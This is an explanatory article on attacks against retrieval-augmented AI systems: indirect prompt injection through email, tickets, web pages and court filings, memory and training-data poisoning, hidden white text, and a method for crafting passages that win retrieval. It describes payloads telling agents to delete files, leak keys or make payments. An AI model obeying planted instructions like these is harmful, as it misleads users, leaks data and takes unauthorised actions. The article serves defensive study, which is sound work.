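# Prompt injection and other attacks on retrieval-augmented AI systems, from stored data to user interface

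## How does a retrieval-augmented system work, and where can an attacker reach it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The text it learned from ends at some date and does not include a given company's internal files. If an employee asks about last month's change to the travel rules, the model may give a plausible but wrong answer. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches a collection for material relevant to the question and gives it to the model along with the question. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2020 paper from Facebook's AI research group. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) cites industry figures that put enterprise use above 50%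 in 2024, up from 31% the year before.

Retrieval also gives attackers a new way to change a system's answers. They may only need to alter something the model will read later, without modifying the model or typing anything into it.

Suppose an employee asks their company's chat assistant, "How do I submit my travel reimbursement?" The correct answer is in the finance department's travel policy, which requires staff to file a form in the expense portal within thirty days and attach the receipts. The policy goes through several steps before an answer reaches the employee's screen, and different people have access to each step.

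### From the data lake to the screen

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into an offline phase, which builds the searchable collection before anyone asks a question, and an online phase, which answers questions from it. An attacker can therefore corrupt the collection during the offline phase, possibly weeks before a user's question retrieves the corrupted material.

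The material in the collection comes from several places. The travel policy sits on a shared drive, a wiki page explains the expense portal, the help desk has a few hundred old tickets about late refunds, and hotels write to a travel mailbox. The company copies all of it into a data lake, a large central store for raw files, tables, logs and messages from many sources. Far more people can write to these sources than have a say in travel policy. Finance controls the policy document, but any employee can edit the wiki, and anyone who knows the address can write to the mailbox.

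Ingestion software then extracts the text from each item in the lake. When it processes a PDF, it may keep little besides the characters, losing the layout, font size and colour. A white sentence on a white background, invisible to a human reader, then comes out as legible as the title.

Next the software cuts the text into passages. Mu and colleagues explain that passage size is a compromise, because a long passage blurs its central point and a short one can split an idea. The cutting also matters for security, because a paragraph of the travel policy and a paragraph of a hotel's email become similar-looking blocks of plain text unless the software stores where each came from.

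An embedding model turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The offline phase ends when the lists are stored in a vector index, a database that finds the stored texts closest in meaning to a question.

When the employee presses Enter, the same embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers, and the retriever compares this list with the stored ones. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the step as

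$$R(q, D) = \mathrm{Top}_K\big(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D_1$ to $D_N$ are the stored texts, $E$ is the embedding model and $\sigma$ is a similarity score. The retriever keeps the $K$ texts with the highest scores, which is called top-K retrieval. A common choice for $\sigma$ is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the geometric length of each embedding.

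Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question has the embedding (3, 4) and the passage on filing claims has (4, 3). Both arrows have length 5, so the score is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A passage about the canteen with the embedding (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. A planted passage with the embedding (3, 4) would score 1 and rank above the genuine passage on filing claims, because the formula doesn't account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that compares the question with the shortlisted passages more closely, but it also scores them by relevance.

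The system now assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets for one answer: the developer's instructions, the retrieved passages and the question. Space is limited, and Palanisamy and colleagues treat this assembly step as a separate attack surface because reordering passages, shortening them or displacing one with another can change the answer. If K is three and three planted passages outrank the policy, the model never receives the policy.

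The model generates an answer from the context, and the chat window displays it, perhaps turning web addresses into links. An agent is a language model that can also act through tools, for example by sending email, running code or querying a database. A travel assistant of this kind might file the claim itself. In its security framework, Databricks (2026), a company that sells a data platform, describes standard RAG as linear and read-only, meaning that the system retrieves from a fixed collection and writes an answer. An agent instead works in a loop, planning, calling a tool, looking at the result and deciding what to call next. Databricks concludes that in the read-only design the damage stays within the retrieved data. This seems to understate the risk slightly, since a chat window that automatically loads images or link previews can carry data out of the company even when the model has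 no tools.

Who can write and who can read at each stage depends on the installation. For the travel assistant, a typical arrangement would be this:

| Stage | Who can write to it or change it | Who can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and data lake | Finance staff, wiki editors, outsiders who send email or upload files | Staff with permission for each source, administrators of the lake |
| Ingestion and splitting | Engineers, and indirectly every author of a source | The ingestion account, often with very wide access |
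| Embedding and vector index | Engineers, the indexing account, the supplier of the embedding model | Administrators, the retrieval service, the hosting company if there is one |
| Top-K retrieval | The employee through the wording of the question, engineers who tune the ranking | The retrieval service, staff with access to its logs |
| Assembly of the context | The developer, the employee, the authors of the retrieved passages | The model, its host, staff with access to its logs |
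| Generation | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the model | The model's host and the application |
| Display or action | The model through its output, the application's developers | The employee, and any outside server that a link, image or tool contacts |

An attacker's route into the system depends heavily on whether they work for the organisation. Ward and Harguess contrast an outsider, who must first scout the system and find an opening such as an upload form, with an employee or contractor who already has access to the document store and can start planting malicious content at once. They also describe a well-meaning colleague who uploads a compromised file without checking it.

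### Why text in a document can act as a command

The table has one row in which three parties with very different standing write into the same text. For that stage and the next, Tran and colleagues give the formula

$$y = F(q, R(q, D), P)$$

where $F$ is the model, $P$ the developer's instruction prompt and $y$ the answer. On paper the model has three separate inputs. In a running system it usually has one. Software joins the instructions, the passages and the question into a single text and converts it into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and the model computes each next token from the whole sequence.

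Developers put delimiters around the retrieved passages or special markers before the user's turn, and model makers train their models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the priority is a learned tendency that can be strong or weak, rather than an enforced rule.

The training that makes the assistant useful also makes it vulnerable here. A model learns from many examples to follow instructions, and it tends to follow them wherever they appear. The travel policy is full of instructions, such as "file the form", "attach the receipts" and "write to this address", which the model should report to the employee as information. If the next passage contains an instruction addressed to the assistant, the model should ignore it. Both kinds of instruction are in ordinary English, and their grammar doesn't show which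 to report and which to ignore.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a website builds a command in SQL, the language of most databases, by pasting in what a visitor typed, and a visitor who types the right characters can break out of the intended command and run another. Programmers solved this with the prepared statement, which fixes the command in advance and leaves placeholders whose contents the database treats only as data. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* draws lessons for language models from this history. Both attacks work by putting data where a machine expects commands, but no placeholder for a language model yet gives the same guarantee, and whether anyone can ever fully fix prompt injection remains an open question.

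Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of prompt injection in systems that retrieve text. They studied attackers who leave text where the system will find it, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They compared processing such text to executing arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-based chat, code-completion tools, and applications they had built. When a user opened the Bing sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions hidden from human visitors on the current web page could steer the model.

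Their taxonomy also covers delivery. An attacker can leave text on a web page or in a code repository for the system to retrieve, email it to an assistant that processes the inbox, or trick users into pasting it. A short first text can make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Demonstrations on early products showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeed. The products have changed many times since, but retrieved text still goes into the same sequence as the instructions.

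### Injection, jailbreaking and poisoning

Writers use the names for these attacks loosely, and some attacks fit two of them. The attacks differ in who supplies the text, what the text is meant to override, and whether it changes the context of one answer or the model itself. In all of them, the payload is the part of the planted text meant to achieve the attacker's aim.

Direct prompt injection is text sent by the user that overrides the developer's instructions. For example, an employee might tell the travel assistant to ignore its instructions and rule on whether his claim will be approved, which the developer has forbidden. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also counts accidental cases, in which a user's innocent wording makes the assistant behave in unintended ways.

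In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. A hotel brochure in the travel mailbox contains a line telling AI assistants to send staff to an outside website for their refunds. The victim is the employee who asks an ordinary question about reimbursement.

Jailbreaking tries to get a model past the limits its maker trained into it, such as a refusal to help with fraud. For example, an employee who wants a forged taxi receipt might wrap the request in a story about a fictional assistant without restrictions. Greshake and colleagues mention this technique, as well as the pretence of a "developer mode". A jailbreak usually comes from the user, but a retrieved document can also contain one.

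Knowledge poisoning means planting false or slanted content in a collection so that answers based on it are wrong, with or without hidden instructions. For example, somebody changes the deadline for filing a claim on the wiki from thirty days to ninety. The page contains no command to the model, but the assistant misinforms the employee when it retrieves the page and summarises it correctly.

Poisoning training data changes the model. Suppose the company fine-tunes its assistant on past help-desk conversations, and an attacker adds doctored ones in which every question about Lisbon ends with a recommendation for a particular travel agency. The bias is then in the model's parameters, so deleting the conversations does not remove it. The company has to retrain the model or go back to an older version. To fix the false wiki page, the company would only have to correct it and refresh the index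 and any copies.

A single document can combine several of these. Tran and colleagues point out that an injected document may serve as misleading evidence, as a carrier of instructions, or as material that is retrieved only when a question contains a certain trigger. The distinction still matters in practice, because a filter that looks for commands addressed to an AI may catch the hotel brochure but will miss the wiki page.

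### What can go wrong

Security engineers traditionally sort harms by which property an attack damages. Integrity fails when the assistant gives a wrong answer that the attacker wanted, and the employee misses the deadline or types bank details into a stranger's website. Availability fails when the assistant refuses or is unable to answer a legitimate question, for instance because a planted passage makes it reply that it may not discuss reimbursements. Confidentiality fails when the assistant reveals information to someone with no right to it, such as a colleague's claim for a trip to a clinic. The leak is called exfiltration if the attacker gets the data sent somewhere he can read it.

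The fourth kind of harm is unauthorised action, such as when the assistant changes the bank account on a claim or forwards a file without being asked. Some classifications do not list unauthorised actions separately and instead treat them as something any of the other harms may escalate into. They deserve a separate category because an employee can question a strange answer before acting on it, but cannot prevent a transfer that an agent has already made.

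### Four surfaces, and where researchers have looked

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the attacks along the pipeline and distinguishes four surfaces. Before retrieval, an attacker plants content in the sources, as with the false wiki page. At retrieval, the attacker tampers with the query, the ranking or the retriever so that the system returns the wrong passages, even if the collection itself is clean. After retrieval, hostile text already in the context influences the model, as with the line in the hotel brochure. The fourth surface is knowledge extraction, as when someone keeps questioning the travel assistant until it reveals whose claims are in the collection or what they contain.

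Xu and colleagues class 64 papers as mainly about attacks. Of these, 42 belong to the first surface, 5 to the second, 1 to the third and 16 to the fourth, so nearly two thirds of this research starts with planted content. The literature that Mu and colleagues selected leans the same way, with data poisoning the largest single topic at 28.4%.

The third surface has only one paper because of how Xu and colleagues count. They enter each paper once, at the first point where the attacker acts. An attack that plants a document full of commands therefore counts under planting, even if all the damage happens after retrieval, and several well-known attacks are counted this way. A large benchmark for indirect injection counts as an evaluation study, so it is not among the 64. That leaves the 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, the founding work of a busy field.

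The counts also depend on how the works were selected. Xu and colleagues searched for works released from May 2020 through April 2026 with a retrieval term and a security term in the title or abstract. A language model screened the results, leaving 552 eligible works. Experts chose 132 of these, and references led to three more. The search probably missed research on injection against agents that doesn't use retrieval terms. The counts measure what researchers chose to write about, which may have little to do with what attackers do.

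The survey also divides its 64 papers by how specific the attacker's target is, regardless of the surface attacked. In 33 papers, the attacker knows the target beforehand, either a particular question or a particular record. In the other 31, the aim is broader, such as slanting every future answer on some topic or extracting as much of the collection as possible. The reimbursement question suits the narrower kind of attack well because half the company asks it in nearly the same words.

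### How industry divides the same ground

The survey leaves out attacks that stay within the user's prompt or the model's parameters, so it covers only part of the serving interface. This interface is everything that carries requests to a running model and answers back, including programming interfaces, model servers, links and chat windows. Frameworks written for companies cover more of it.

Databricks organises its framework by system component. Version 2.0, from February 2025, has 12 components and 62 risks, running from raw data through models and serving to platform security. It lists tampering with a RAG system's documents under raw data, data poisoning under datasets, and prompt injection and jailbreaks as separate entries under request handling. The 2026 extension added agents as a thirteenth component with 35 new risks, bringing the total to 97. *Agentic AI Security*, by Veuve, Khawaja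 and colleagues, divides the new risks into those of the agent's own reasoning and memory, those of the servers that offer it tools, and those of its connection to such servers. A company can assign each entry to the team responsible, but an attack that crosses several components is spread over several entries.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a much shorter list of the ten most serious risks for applications that use language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

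1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, which covers system prompts and other text that users should not see
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

These categories mix causes with effects and overlap considerably. If the hotel brochure led an agent to send claims data to an outside address, the event would be primarily a prompt injection, but also a disclosure, a case of excessive agency, and arguably poisoning. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which dates from December 2025 according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

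For its 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents, and the two disagreed about the top risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP still ranked it first, reasoning that companies work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the low count could also mean that few attackers have tried so far. Some incidents may also be reported as something else. An employee who loses money because the assistant passed on a false refund address will probably report a fraud, and may never learn that a brochure caused it.

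## How does hostile text get into the stored data, and who plants it?

The hotel brochure reached the travel assistant by email, probably the easiest route because the attacker needs only the mailbox's address. The travel mailbox has to accept messages from strangers so that hotels can confirm bookings. A connector, a program that copies items from one system to another, uses a company account to copy every message into the data lake. Unless the engineers keep the sender's name with each passage, the text will then appear to come from the company.

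Calendar invitations work in much the same way. Depending on its settings, a calendar program may add an event before the recipient has replied, and the description field can hold several paragraphs. An assistant that reads the calendar then receives a stranger's words as part of the employee's own schedule. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that attacks through the data an assistant reads may need no direct input from the user.

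Planting text in a customer ticket takes slightly more effort, such as opening an account or inventing a plausible complaint. A ticket keeps the customer's words and the staff's replies in one record. Companies like to index old tickets because they contain worked solutions, so the customer's text also goes into the data lake, labelled as support knowledge.

Some organisations have to accept files from outsiders, such as CVs from job applicants, invoices from suppliers and motions from litigants, which they then store under their own reference numbers. In December 2025, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor hid text in a document and gave it to Vincent, the assistant of the legal research platform vLex. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* recounts that the text made a fake login screen appear in the chat window. An attacker would only have needed to leave such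 a document where a lawyer would pick it up. vLex has since fixed the flaw.

To plant hostile text in crawled web pages, an attacker needs a website or a comment box on someone else's. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and traced who had planted the injections they found. Site operators had planted 80.6% of them, contributors such as people posting job advertisements 17.6%, and commenters 1.8%. When a company's crawler saves such a page, the page goes into a company folder, which might be labelled "hotel information".

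On a shared drive, the attacker is usually an insider, who may need very few access rights. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that searches a company's files on SharePoint. Their hypothetical attacker, a saleswoman, could create a document and share it with colleagues but could not open their other files. She first wrote a false sales report, but Copilot showed the sales director both the false and the genuine report, with links, which would probably have made him suspicious. After she added a sentence saying that her report overrode all others, Copilot presented only her figures. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without the right to do something gets a more privileged program to do it.

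An employee who can edit the genuine travel policy, or a thief with that employee's password, has the strongest position because he can change the correct document instead of competing with it. The edit comes from the expected account, in the expected folder, and the lake copies it like any other revision. Attackers without an account can still add text to some internal records, including software logs, which often store what visitors type.

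None of these routes guarantees an effect, since most stored passages never match a question closely enough to reach the model.

### Text that people don't see

On several of these routes, a person may look at the file before or after the software does. Attackers can get past that person with text that doesn't show on the screen, such as the white sentence in a PDF, because a simple extractor still collects it. This also works on web pages.

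CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a warning to judges from the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts in Brazil, lists the main ways to hide text. The text can match the background colour, use a tiny font or lie beneath another object. It can also be stored in a file's properties or in comments that few readers open. Some characters have no width, so they are invisible on screen, but the software still receives them.

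The ingestion software determines which hidden instructions reach the model. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, built a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, one in a visible note and five hidden. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text. His extractor dropped the other two, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description, but another extractor might keep both.

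Extracting plain text from a page also removes evidence that might help a model recognise an injection. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from real pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each page in four forms. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with either the full HTML or a structured snapshot of the page as displayed, and 0.2% with the server's complete raw response. The researchers attribute the difference to code and layout, which show that a passage is hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like everything around it. The 0.2% figure makes the models look somewhat safer than they are, because 25.8% of the runs on raw responses ended in an error, which the researchers attribute to inputs too long for some models.

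This result matters for retrieval systems because many of them store plain text. On plain text, small models complied in 8% of runs and the other groups in 2.4% to 3.4%. These rates come from summarising a single page, so they don't directly predict what an assistant with tools and its own safeguards would do.

### What remains after deletion

If a colleague notices the line in the hotel brochure and deletes the email, the data lake may still hold a copy of the message, along with the extracted text, the passages, their embeddings, cached answers and a backup. Each copy disappears only when a program compares it with the source, which may never happen for backups and exported files. To delete the brochure completely, the company needs a record of everything its software made from it.

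RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured this delay in 2024. They removed content from SharePoint, put the same question to Copilot repeatedly, and timed how long the old content kept appearing:

| What they removed | Planted false report | Genuine document |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 42 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Only the relevant text, leaving the file in place | 74 seconds | 183 seconds |

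The delay could help an attacker hide his involvement. An answer based on the deleted report still included a link to it, but the link was broken, so the reader could not check who had written the report. The delay also created a privacy risk. If someone shared a confidential file by mistake and quickly withdrew it, Copilot could still reveal its contents for a few minutes.

These windows are short, but they apply to one product in 2024. A company that refreshes its index once a night would leave the deleted text available for hours. RoyChowdhury and colleagues also describe a slower process that can keep the false claim available after any cache has expired. An employee who trusts the false answer repeats it in his own report. The attacker deletes the original, but the assistant then retrieves the employee's report, which has an honest author and no visible connection to the attack.

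Crawled collections have the same problem on a larger scale. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited the live pages in January 2026, about 34% of the injections they had found in visible or hidden page elements were gone. The October 2025 archive still contains them, so any collection built from it will too. Other injections stay online for a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about 66% already contained an injection then. That sample leaves out pages whose owners had removed the text before October 2025, so the typical lifetime is probably shorter than this figure suggests.

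### Poisoning an assistant's memory

Some assistants also store text themselves, in a long-term memory of notes or past tasks that they retrieve later, often with the same similarity search they use for documents. A hostile instruction that gets into this memory can affect conversations unrelated to the email or web page it came from, and deleting that source doesn't delete the saved note.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can write a few records directly into an agent's memory. The researchers used a computer search to find a trigger, a short string of words that moves a question's embedding into a separate region from those of ordinary questions. Questions containing the trigger then retrieve the poisoned records, and other questions rarely do. They tested agents for driving, question answering and health records. The attack succeeded on average in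 more than 80% of cases with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by 1% or less. But the attacker must also get the trigger into the victim's question.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can plant records without write access. The attack, MINJA, uses ordinary questions to an agent that saves its exchanges in a memory shared by all users. The attacker might ask about one patient and add a hint that leads the agent to reason that this patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent saves this faulty reasoning, and the attacker repeats the question with shorter and shorter hints until the saved record contains a normal-looking question followed by the faulty reasoning. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the record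 as an example of how to proceed and looks up the wrong patient.

In the tests, the malicious records entered the memory in more than 95% of attempts, and in most settings the attack then succeeded in over 70% of cases. The attack depends heavily on users sharing one memory. If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each user, a stranger cannot poison it just by asking questions, but might still poison it through an email that the assistant reads.

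### When the lake also feeds training

Companies also use their data lakes to train or fine-tune models, so a planted document can change a model's parameters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that about 250 documents were enough to poison a model at every size they tried. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical number of documents.

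The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the clean data. They also varied the amount of clean data and repeated each setting three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. In this case, the model would write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce nonsense.

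The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The experiment is limited because gibberish, though easy to measure, is not very useful to most attackers, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. In a second series on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share. Further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, only in fine-tuning. There too the number of poisoned examples mattered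 more than their share. This is a risk for a company that fine-tunes on its own tickets, because an outsider could conceivably write a few hundred of them.

### Planted text on the public web

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the hostile text themselves. Google looked for text planted by others in several monthly editions of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

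The real cases included pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests to recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site had text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were written to steal data, and some told the agent to delete the user's files. Google judged these crude and unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many pages that represents.

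Khodayari and colleagues do give counts. They found injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, or about eight pages in a million. With two further sources, chosen to find more examples, the total was 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Sorted by apparent aim, with some counted more than once, they divide as follows:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
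| Keep personal or copyrighted material from being reused | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI visitors reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or system prompts | 13 | 10 |

Most of this text seems to come from website owners annoyed by scrapers, the programs that copy their pages in bulk. Much of the wording is reused, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases. The count of cases is a minimum, because the search relied on known phrases and would miss unusual wording or other languages. It would also miss sites that show the hostile text only to AI agents.

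About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends ahead of the page and browsers don't display. Signals Corps later scanned 217 million web responses and found nearly 8,000 sites sending headers addressed to AI systems, according to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*. Only some of these headers were attempts to manipulate the AI systems reading them, and they don't reach an assistant that receives only the page's text.

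Security companies have collected examples that look more like crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten found by the firm Forcepoint. One instructs a coding assistant to delete files, another asks for a secret access key, and a third gives a payment link, the sum of $5,000 and the steps for completing the transfer. Forcepoint's researcher concludes from these details that the author meant the payment payload for immediate use. That is plausible, but a prankster could have written the same text, and the report mentions no agent that paid. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text designed to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*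 (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

Attackers also plant instructions in the add-ons that agents install. Ox Security examined about 542,000 open-source components between July and October 2026 and flagged some as suspicious, including MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data, and skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the flagged servers and 26% of the flagged skills contained injected instructions or manipulated tools. The rate among all add-ons must be lower, because these percentages cover only flagged components.

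Researchers at Forever Security found a planted instruction file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents look for files with its name and treat the contents as guidance. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the file resembled ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which can let whoever holds them into an account without a password. The researchers say they stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. They later reproduced the attack with two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They could not determine how the file got there, but they suspect a compromised website dropped it through the browser.

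### Hidden commands in court filings

Court records are unusually clear evidence because courts keep every document and must give reasons when they punish someone. In July 2026, a plaintiff representing himself in Connecticut filed a motion with instructions in tiny white type for any AI system to agree with him. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that someone at the court noticed extra white space. The plaintiff called the filing an audit of the court's systems, and his later filings contained more hidden messages.

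The instructions could not have influenced the court, because Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* explains that the judge still treated the attempt as misconduct and withdrew the man's right to file electronically. The news site 404 Media later ran a single test with one model, giving the motion to ChatGPT and asking for a ruling. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When asked about the hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them, and that they gave reason to doubt the plaintiff's good faith.

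Some Brazilian courts use AI to process filings. In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas fined two lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about R$84,000, for including white text addressed to AI systems in a filing. Mondaq credits Galileu, the labour courts' AI system, with flagging the passage before the model processed it, but OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso, writes that the court discovered the command while examining the file. The lawyers' client won part of the claim, but only after the defendant had failed to respond.

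Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the highest court for most non-constitutional matters, also found hidden commands in its case files and opened an inquiry on 20 May. The court says its AI system has safeguards that stop such commands from running (GZH, *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos*, 2026). By 11 November it had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to Bonin's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026).

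Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) had its first such case in September. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the lawyer admitted the tactic and attributed it to "anguish", and that Justice Zanin denied using AI for his votes. In early November, RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reported a fine over a hidden command at the court.

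None of these reports identifies a case in which hidden text changed a judgment. Such a case could have gone unnoticed, however, because a slightly slanted summary would be hard to recognise, and a judge who relied on one might never learn why it was slanted.

### A cloud provider's own prompts

Hostile text can also come from a company the user pays. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer's report from December 2026 that the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider, was returning instructions to his AI agent. After about an hour of normal use, requests for ordinary account information began to fail, and some replies contained a long request in English for the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, and the agent's own task and instructions.

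The developer checked for tampering with the connection and found that the server's certificate was valid. The text also appeared in a different program when that program identified itself as the official tool. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent such prompts, which it described as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop. It blamed a high rate of requests, but in the developer's tests a single request could produce the text.

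He supplied none of the information. The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had done so, and the company has not said whether it received any.

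## How does a planted document come to be retrieved?

The travel assistant passes only the K best-matching passages to the model, so the hostile line in the hotel brochure matters only if its passage is one of them. To get in, a planted passage needs a higher cosine similarity to the question than all but K − 1 of the genuine passages. It therefore has to beat the genuine passage in place K:

$$\cos\big(E(q), E(t)\big) > s_K(q)$$

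Here $E(q)$ and $E(t)$ are the embeddings of the question and the planted text, and $s_K(q)$ is the K-th highest score among the genuine passages.

Suppose K is 5 and an employee asks how to submit a travel reimbursement. The five best genuine passages score 0.96, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.85. A planted passage scoring 0.89 would take fourth place and displace the one with 0.85. A planted passage scoring 0.80 would not reach the model, however persuasive its instructions.

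A command addressed to an AI assistant usually has little to do with travel expenses, so on its own it scores badly. The attacker can raise the score by adding words that match the question. As a simplification, suppose the embedding of a text is the sum of the embeddings of its parts. The question has the embedding (3, 4) and the command (4, −3), which gives a score of 0. If the added words contribute (6, 8), the whole text has the embedding (10, 5), with a length of about 11.2. The score is then (30 + 20) / (5 × 11.2), or about 0.89, which puts the text containing the unchanged command in fourth place.

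### Finding the words that win retrieval

Many early experiments on indirect prompt injection skipped the retrieval step. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual shortcuts. In some tests, the user asked the assistant to read the latest email, which was the malicious one. In others, the collection contained only the malicious text, or the user's question included a special trigger. These tests measure how a model reacts to malicious text, but not whether an ordinary question would retrieve it.

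Chang and colleagues addressed this question in a January 2026 paper, which they presented at that year's USENIX Security conference. They used 11 collections from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems, covering web pages, medicine, finance, scientific abstracts and other material. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted a single text and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. The payload, an instruction to answer only "Yes", never reached the top five in any collection when planted on its own.

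An attacker may next try putting a copy of the expected question in front of the payload. This helps, but not reliably. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it worked only about 20% of the time.

The researchers instead treat the planted text as two parts, a short opening that gets it retrieved and the payload that follows. The attacker writes the payload first, in any form, and then searches for an opening that suits it. The search requires only the embedding service, which returns the embedding of any text for a small fee. The attacker doesn't need to see the collection or any model's internal parameters.

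The attacker can't try every opening, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> openings of ten tokens. Chang and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, a technique from the 1990s that makes random guesses and uses the best ones to improve the next guesses. Their program draws 5,000 random openings, puts each in front of the payload, and requests the embeddings from the service. It computes how similar each text is to the expected question and keeps the best fifth. The more often a token appears at a given position in this group, the more likely the program is to draw it there in the next round. After 30 rounds, the program takes the best opening it has found, typically a jumble of words related to the question.

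The search needs at most 150,000 requests to the embedding service. It cost about $0.21 per target question with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and $0.76 with the most expensive service tested. With three smaller open models, the search took 1.6 to 7.6 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

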